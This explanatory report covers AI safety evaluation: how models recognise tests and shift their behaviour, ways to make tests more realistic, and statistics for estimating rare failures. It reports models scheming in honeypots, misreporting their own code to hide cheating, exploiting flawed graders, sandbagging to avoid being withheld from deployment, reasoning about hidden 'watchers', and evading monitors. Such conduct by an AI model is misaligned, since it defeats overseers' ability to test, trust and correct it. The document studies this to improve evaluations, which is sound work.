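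A randomised trial is better than observation at exposing a wrong belief about how much AI helps. METR's first trial combined random assignment with screen recordings, so it could test that belief and also show how developers worked. An observer might have noticed the developers waiting for the AI and cleaning up its code, but only the comparison with tasks done without AI could show that they were working more slowly.

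## Do models behave the same when they are being tested?

The developers in METR's first trial knew that researchers were recording their screens, so they may not have worked as they normally do. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Evaluation awareness means either this ability or a model's stated belief that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. Some models do behave better when told that a test measures their behaviour, but others have done worse in tests than in real use, possibly because they misunderstood what the tests were for.

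### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Figures for evaluation awareness can refer to three different things:

- **Detection** is whether a model can tell a test from real use when someone asks it to.
- **Verbalised awareness** is whether the model states, without prompting, that it is in a test. Researchers usually look for this in its written reasoning.
- **Metagaming** is reasoning about how the task is graded, rewarded or overseen. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test, for example if it obeys a rule because a monitor might notice a violation.

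Early work focused on whether models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2 in June 2026. They compared traditional tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with deployment simulation, in which a model continues real past conversations.

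| Source of the runs | Detection | Verbalised awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a forbidden goal) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
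| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (research questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Detection rates near 100% are less alarming than they look, because they show that the transcripts contained clues, not that the model noticed them while working or acted on them. The detector was a separate run of GPT-5.2, which classified each transcript after reading all of it. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real conversations mostly came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

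The other two measures are closer to what the model was doing at the time, and they can differ greatly. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about one run in 80 but reasoned about grading or oversight in three out of four. An evaluator who searched only for statements like "this is a test" would have missed nearly all of the reasoning about grading or oversight. The zeros for ordinary capability tests are expected, because the monitor was designed to detect mentions of alignment tests specifically.

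### Where the awareness comes from

Some of this reasoning appears to be a by-product of training models to be more capable. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stretch of o3's training, before any safety training, that rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. During it, verbalised awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. Their explanation is that thinking about how a task is marked helps a model score well on many kinds of task. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

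Metagaming can also be hard to spot. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this.

A fall in metagaming is also hard to interpret. One scenario pushes the model to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the capability training and o3's release, misaligned actions in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to distinguish these two explanations.

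Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as its words. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

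This sounds like direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects the model's behaviour, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how. Mythos 5.2 might have refused a harmful request because it thought it was being tested, or gone along with one because it thought nobody could get hurt, and the 43% would include both cases. Readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to judge how far to discount Anthropic's alignment results.

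### Evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test

A honeypot is a realistic opportunity to misbehave that researchers set up to see whether a model will take it. In Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, researchers placed honeypots in four production codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their task, for example through system prompts or planted documentation. Even an arbitrary goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming. Models usually schemed less when they recognised the test, but some still misbehaved. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the scheming rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, but recognising a test could still have a similar effect on models that haven't been given such goals.

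In November 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026) published *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice added one line to the start of the prompt for a honeypot that models often cheat on: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had written about models lacking this kind of situational awareness.

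The study was informal and took a couple of days. It used one environment and one added line, which peralice chose because it was the most informative of the changes tried in the earlier work. No real user would write such a line, so the result may not apply when a model has to work out for itself that it is in a test. In the post's original title, peralice called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but changed the title after a commenter raised doubts.

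Fable 5.2 had also cheated the least on a larger set of honeypots that peralice was developing. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5, and hardly ever cheated in most environments. In some of the runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first blamed faulty graders. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that hid what the solution was doing.

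peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grader was flawed by accident, and the model exploited the flaw. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the big improvement is limited to traps it can tell apart from normal work. One task is weak evidence for this, but anyone reporting a very low cheating rate should run this kind of check.

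Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were in a test, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

### Evidence that models behave worse in tests

OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked at long agent tasks in which the model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. It compared six models' success rates in safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, some substantially.

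The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. To find out whether a model's idea of the purpose affects its behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

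The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use. Testers tend to choose difficult cases, and "comparable" decisions aren't identical, so models might do worse in tests even if they never recognised that they were being tested. The experiment changed only the description of the test, so it shows that a model's beliefs about the objective can change its score. It doesn't show that those beliefs account for the whole gap between tests and real use.

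### Can the two results be reconciled?

The two results can mostly be reconciled, because the line that peralice added also says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a strong hint that cheating will count against the model. This is closer to naming the objective than to the bare announcement of a test, which had no effect in OpenAI's experiment.

Both studies would then have the same explanation, which is that a model acts on what it expects the test to reward. It may behave better than in real use if it expects graders to look for honesty, but it may ignore a warning it would otherwise respect if it expects them to care only about finishing the job. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the second possibility in their discussion of metagaming, where a model correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions.

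This doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the same hint. It may not have connected the hint to the shortcut, or it may have seen the connection and cheated anyway. The studies also made different comparisons. peralice compared two versions of a test and had no data from real use, so Fable 5.2's cheating rate on similar work for real users could be above or below 34%. The model may have suspected a trap in some of the runs without the extra line.

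Awareness of being tested can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is about. Evaluators therefore can't yet assume that awareness makes results too optimistic, or correct for it by adding a fixed amount to that rate.

### Making the scenarios more realistic

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues. In version 2.0 of Petri, its automated audit tool, Anthropic tried to remove those that come from the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool results that contradict each other. Other clues come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would often remove the temptation that the test depends on.

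Petri 2.0 uses a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it. If a message looks too implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it. The developers also edited the seed instructions to add concrete background, vary the names and places, remove language implying that nobody was watching, and make opportunities to misbehave subtler and place them later in the conversation.

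They tested these changes on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the edited seeds alone reduced verbalised awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned a test in 40% of transcripts would do so in about 21%. The effect was generally smaller on other companies' models.

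This may not be a fix, because the developers measured only what models wrote, and they had revised the scenarios by hand until models wrote less often that they were being tested. Revising scenarios this way could favour ones that the model finds convincing, but also ones where it notices the test and doesn't mention it. Anthropic expected that unspoken awareness had fallen too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

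The changes also weakened some of the tests. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but judging by the transcripts, some seem to have missed the opportunity because it now came later and among a lot of dull material. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might have credited the models with better behaviour. Rates of most other misbehaviour stayed broadly similar. Awareness may have made little difference in these scenarios, or the models may still have recognised them as tests.

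Tests must also become more realistic as new models are released. Anthropic already used similar classifiers in its internal audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and its internal measure of awareness has since risen with each of the recent models that cheema lists.

### Using real conversations and real code

Evaluators can avoid most of the artificial clues by building tests from real material. For GPT-5.2, every measure of awareness in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. By contrast, metagaming was 7 to 630 times as common in traditional tests as in real use.

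This was an easy case, though, because Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't read like its own. Simulated tools give an agent more chances to notice something wrong, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's replays.

Ordinary conversations also contain few serious temptations. A model could behave well in 100,000 requests for recipes and cover letters without having a chance to sabotage anything. Placing honeypots in real codebases, as in *AutoHoney*, is one way to combine a natural setting with a real temptation. On the forum LessWrong, the researcher Igor Ivanov reports that a method called LURE made scheming tests indistinguishable from production data. The planted temptation could still reveal that the situation is a test, so each new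 model needs its own check.

Ivanov argues that it would be acceptable if realistic tests made models suspect they were being tested even in real use. A model that can't tell the difference can't behave well only during tests. But this protects users only while the model remains unsure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that may conclude nobody will check its actions because privacy rules limit what the developer keeps. If it had behaved well only because it expected checks, it might stop.

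### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can leave the test as it is and try to make the model less able to recognise it. A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can look for a pattern in them (a vector) that differs between test scenarios and ordinary conversations. They then suppress that pattern while the model works through a test. If the model misbehaves more, recognising the test may have been making it behave better.

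Anthropic has done this in its own audits. A system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing a vector for "Testing vs. Conversation" in one Claude model reduced its verbalised awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of an unmodified Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Longterm Wiki, which collects other people's findings, gives figures for similar work on Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing certain features cut verbalised awareness from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised misalignment from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

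Interfering with a model's activity can make it behave worse by damaging it. Anthropic checked for this by suppressing random vectors, which had much smaller effects. That makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but the vector may represent more than test recognition. One of the Sonnet 4.5 features responded to "fake or suspicious content". A model with this feature suppressed may be worse at noticing fraudulent requests, so it might help a fraudster for reasons unrelated to test recognition.

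The suppression may also be incomplete. Anthropic's other evaluation-awareness vectors had little effect, and a model can stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. Incomplete suppression would make the measured effect too small, while the previous problem would make it too large, so the 1% to 9% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it believed the tests were real situations. The experiments do show that a score of 0% can depend partly on something other than a stable tendency to behave well. Outside evaluators usually can't repeat the experiments because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

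### How awareness affects each kind of test

Test awareness does little to distort most capability benchmarks, because the evaluator wants the model's best effort and an exam format makes the task clear. The exception is when a model has a reason to do badly. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score would stop its developer from deploying it, and the released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs. Benchmarks of safe behaviour are more vulnerable to test awareness, which can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

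Automated audits are particularly vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested, because another model invents the whole scenario. These audits can still uncover failures, but their rankings are less reliable when some models are better than others at recognising a test. A model may rank higher because it is better at spotting invented scenarios.

In a task-based test, an agent can spend hours exploring files and tools that might reveal it is being tested. GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 29% of its SWE-Bench runs. Such reasoning can encourage cheating, for example when a model considers whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut, as o3 did during training. A model may also use its belief that it is being tested as an excuse, as Mythos 5 did when it described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

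Replay is probably the method least affected by test awareness, at least for single replies in ordinary chats. Human baselines mostly concern capability, where awareness matters less, and the human participants also know they are being tested. In an uplift study, real people write the requests in their own words, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. It could still recognise a trial of dangerous biology and withhold help, which would make the measured uplift too low.

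### Does a clean result still carry information?

*GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest flagship model family, argues that it is hard to be confident that Astra is relatively well aligned, because Astra is highly aware of tests and very good at evading monitors. The commentary accepts OpenAI's claims that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in practice, but disputes that a better score shows Astra is better aligned.

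A simple calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from finding no misbehaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one of two types. One type always behaves well, while the other behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. An evaluator runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

If the second type recognises 99% of tests, its chance of misbehaving in any one run is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. It would get through all 100 runs without misbehaving about 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰), so a clean result raises the probability that the model is the good type only from 50% to 55%. If the second type recognises 5% of tests, its chance of misbehaving in any one run is 19%. It would almost never get through all 100 runs, so a clean result would be close to conclusive evidence that the model is the good type.

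The calculation assumes the worst about how a model uses its awareness of being tested, but real models are less consistent. Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% of runs after being told that the benchmark measured behaviour. A later model that never cheats under the same conditions has improved in at least one respect, since it can avoid the shortcut when it has a reason to. This result also counts against simpler explanations for misbehaviour, such as not understanding the rule. But it is much weaker evidence of what the model does when it sees no sign of a test.

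A model that does badly on a test because it misread the objective might have behaved better in real work. The evaluator should therefore check how the model interpreted the objective before treating the failure as typical.

Evaluators could learn more by running each scenario under four conditions: with no description, with a bare statement that it is a test, with the correct objective and with a wrong one. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model that behaves well under all four conditions is at least not relying on being told the correct objective. It might still recognise the scenario as a test every time, so the evaluator also needs evidence from real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. OpenAI's *How we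 measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Sorting existing transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test takes less work, but it can mislead. Models are more likely to mention a test when the trap is crude, and a crude trap may also be easier to resist. Good behaviour in the transcripts that mention a test could therefore be due to the crude trap rather than the model's awareness of being tested.

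## How much testing does it take to find a rare behaviour?

A model that behaves the same in tests and in real use can pass a test by luck, because a rare failure may not come up. The chance of missing a failure depends on how common it is, how many replies the evaluator examines, and how reliably the judge detects it.

### The chance of at least one detection

Let *p* be the prevalence of a failure, here the share of replies that contain it, and let *d* be the chance that the judge notices it when it occurs. Each reply then has a probability *pd* of producing a detected failure. If the replies are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no detection is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, so

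P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations and a deployment simulation that replays one million. With a perfect judge (*d* = 1), the simulation has about a 9.5% chance of detecting a case. If the judge misses half of all cases, the chance falls to 4.9%. Even with a perfect judge, OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of detecting a case.

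### What a clean result rules out

The same formula can be used to work out how common a failure could be when the evaluator has found none. The evaluator looks for the prevalence at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *pd*) ≈ −3. When *pd* is small, ln(1 − *pd*) is very close to −*pd*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / (*nd*)

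Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true prevalence were above this bound, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would show no instances of the behaviour.

| Replies with no failure found | Upper bound, perfect judge | Upper bound, judge that notices one in five |
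|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.015% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.00015% |

A judge this poor is plausible. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge for agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns.

The bound of 0.003% for 100,000 replies happens to match a threshold that OpenAI registered before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above that rate. But they had about 700,000 conversations, for which the rule of three gives roughly 0.0004%. Their threshold is higher mainly because they didn't assume that the audit would recognise a new type of failure from one example. They assumed it would find any type that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any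 of them, or 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the solution of

P(Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9) = 0.005

This gives 0.00286%, a rate at which the sample would contain about 20 cases on average. This standard is more realistic than the rule of three with a perfect judge, but it still assumes that the audit never misses a type of behaviour with ten cases. The audit's detection of calculator hacking alone can't establish that.

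Both calculations also assume independent replies, but replies to the same prompt may not be independent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers ran each prompt three times on each model. They found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the 100,000 replies provide no more evidence than 1,000 would, and the upper bound is 0.3%.

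A clean result is even weaker evidence that a developer has halved an already low failure rate. Kaur compares a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts with one that fails on 0.05%. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, without a failure. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to be testing either model should still see a 44% chance that it is the worse one after a clean run. A modest benchmark is enough for common failures, since 299 clean prompts rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

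Kaur argues that making a test better at distinguishing unsafe models from safe ones usually helps more than making it longer. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. However, evaluators rarely know these two percentages.

### When most of the flags are false

A judge that is right about 99.9% of harmless replies can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 35 in every 100,000 replies contain a failure, which is about how often GPT-5.4 did calculator hacking. If the judge flags 90% of the failures and 0.1% of the harmless replies, then for every 100,000 replies it flags just over 30 real failures and about 100 harmless replies.

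| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 real failures | 31.5 | 3.5 |
| 99,965 harmless replies | 100 | 99,865 |

Only about one flag in four is real, and an evaluator who simply counted flags would report a rate nearly four times too high.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, there is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity (the same quantity as *d* above) and *a* its false-alarm rate. The share of replies it flags is *f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* gives

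*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

In the example, this is (0.001315 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 35 per 100,000, as it should be.

For rare failures, the correction depends heavily on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate is 0.1% but the evaluator believes it is 0.12%, the estimate drops to about 13 per 100,000. If they believe it is 0.08%, the estimate rises to 57. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points would require people to label about 96,000 harmless replies, which would defeat the purpose of having an AI judge. Lee and colleagues show that about 200 labelled examples can give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points in a typical case, but in that case the judge marks 30% of answers correct. With too few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four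 corrected rates for one dataset were below zero because there were only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates.

Having people check a sample of the flags takes much less work. If they check 100 of the 131 flags and confirm 24, the evaluator can estimate that about 31 of the 131 are real. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) does this for risky combinations of agent "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Software flagged 78,878 possible risks. After people audited a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that only about 14,400 (18%) were valid.

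Checking the flagged replies doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. In the example, the 99,869 unflagged replies contain only three or four failures, so a random sample of 1,000 of them has about a 3.5% chance of including even one. Evaluators can instead run the judge on known failures, such as confirmed cases from earlier models, to measure its sensitivity, which is the share of failures it flags. They can then divide the number of failures found among the flagged replies by that share. In the example, dividing 31.5 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 35 failures in total.

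This assumes that the new model's failures are as easy to spot as the old ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a similar assumption by having AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Subtracting a judge's false-alarm rate from its sensitivity gives a score of 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to confirm the wrong ranking. Evaluators should therefore label some replies from each new model.

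### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Plain sampling doesn't distinguish a prompt that nearly caused a failure from one that was never going to. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish them by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts.

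Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

They extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back to a probability. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt causes a failure once in 10,000 replies and the one-in-1,000 prompt does so once in 1,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, and along the line it shrinks by the same quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It should be 2.25 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and about 1.69 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. That last prompt would cause a failure in about 2% of replies.

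If each prompt gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the chance that prompt *i* causes a failure. This can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 prompts that each cause a failure once in 100,000 replies, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may only need to know whether to expect one failure a year or thousands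 a day.

The method depends on future prompts coming from the same population as the test prompts, so it can't anticipate users who change their approach after a refusal. The forecast also uses only ten scores, and the line may bend beyond the range tested. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same dangerous answer. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave accurate forecasts.

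### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach is to sample from an altered model that fails often, then correct for the alteration. This is called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a prompt *c* as

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ* | *c*) / *q*(*xᵢ* | *c*)

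Here *xᵢ* is one of *k* replies from the altered model, and *h* is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

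The researchers build the altered model in three steps:

1. They add a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful replies. They can soften the effect by mixing in the original model's word probabilities, or by switching back to the original model partway through a reply.
2. They try different settings on some of the prompts and choose the one expected to give the most stable estimates.
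3. They sample from the chosen model on every prompt and apply the formula.

On 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 plain samples.

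Even an accurate estimate for one prompt can be wrong for another. When another model reworded a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The smaller figure is too low to check by plain sampling, but the size of the change suggests that evaluators should vary the wording before they trust a low rate.

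The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces one of the original's kinds of failure, a modest sample will probably miss that kind and give too low an estimate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem with longer pieces of code, which can go wrong in several ways. They propose a method for developers who have kept the model from before its safety training. Call the earlier model *M* and the safer one *N*. For each possible next token, they calculate

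log *p*_α = log *p*_M + α(log *p*_M − log *p*_N) + constant

The model at α = −1 is the safer one, and the model at α = 0 is the earlier one. Raising α to 0 undoes the safety training, and raising it above 0 continues in the same direction, which makes the failure more common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line. The researchers take one batch of replies where failures are common, calculate both the rate and the slope from it, and extend the line back to α = −1 to estimate the safer model's failure rate.

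In the main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand plain samples typically contain no failures before or after training, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the training helped. A batch of 1,024 samples at α = 4.5 contained 124 failures. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by plain sampling. With roughly 1,000 labelled samples, the method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. It applies to a known failure that the training was meant to suppress, and it requires the line to stay straight well beyond the range that the researchers can easily check.

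Different methods for estimating the probability of still rarer events can err in opposite directions. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several on very small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and gave an estimate of zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks, which seems right as long as the developer has the resources to investigate some false alarms.

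### Finding examples without measuring a rate

A developer who wants to fix a failure may need examples more than a percentage. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, make rare replies likelier during an automated audit with Bloom, the companion tool to Petri. They score each possible next token as

log *p*(token | conversation) + β log *p*(token | conversation and instructions to misbehave)

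Both probabilities come from the model under test. A larger β gives more weight to the version instructed to misbehave, and the researchers exclude tokens that the ordinary model would be very unlikely to choose. The auditor also revises its messages after seeing which conversations scored highest.

This method drew out more of the unwanted behaviour than standard Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, using the same computing time. When the researchers changed only how the model chose its words, one reply was equivalent to between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of 48.5. All four models were small, and an AI judge decided what counted as the behaviour.

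Like Petri's scores, these don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. For one model, the technique raised the scores for political bias and encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts, but ordinary sampling needed 63 replies to match the score for political bias and 898 to match the one for self-harm. The examples are still useful for training, and evaluators could also use them to measure how many real failures their judge notices.

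### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

All of these methods start with a behaviour that somebody has named. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses behaviour that nobody has named yet. It estimates the chance that the next case will belong to a type not yet seen, using the types seen exactly once:

P(next case is a new type) ≈ (number of types seen once) / *n*

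Suppose people read 100,000 randomly chosen replies and find 60 faulty ones, which they sort into 12 types. Five of the types appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next reply contains a new type of fault is 5 / 100,000, or 0.005%. If the next reply is faulty, the estimated chance that its fault is a new type is 5 / 60, or about 8%.

This works because a type with probability *pᵢ* appears exactly once in *n* replies with probability *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by *n* gives Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. As *Forking* (2026) sets out, that sum is exactly the expected probability of meeting a new type after *n* − 1 replies.

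The estimate can be far off when there are few one-off types. The five could easily have been two or eight by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any distribution. For 100,000 draws, the bound is about 1.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a bound that wide is no help when the estimate is 0.005%.

Good–Turing estimation also requires independent draws from the population the evaluator cares about. Red-teaming breaks this condition because testers follow up promising leads. A new model or a new tool changes the population, so the estimate doesn't carry over. If one user triggers the same odd failure four times in a conversation, counting it four times instead of once makes the estimate too low.

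The result also depends on how people sort the failures. They will have few one-off types and a reassuring estimate if they file every false statement under "dishonesty", but many one-off types if they treat each file deletion as its own type. If the judge can't recognise unfamiliar failures, it will report no new types and the formula will give zero. The formula also doesn't measure severity, so the missing 0.005% could be odd punctuation or deleted databases.

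### Searching for many behaviours at once

An evaluator who checks enough behaviours will find some that, by chance, seem to have got worse. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 independent comparisons of behaviours that haven't changed have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Suppose a developer compares two models on 100 behaviours, ten of which are really worse in the new one, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change. On average, the developer will find about eight real changes and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings will be wrong.

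The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests and a significance level of 0.05, each result needs a p-value below 0.0005. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and continues until a p-value misses its threshold. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found six safety failures in 72 cases when models followed the study's recommended policy and one in 72 without it. The p-value was 0.116 before Holm's correction and 0.579 after it, so the researchers treated the difference only as an idea for further study.

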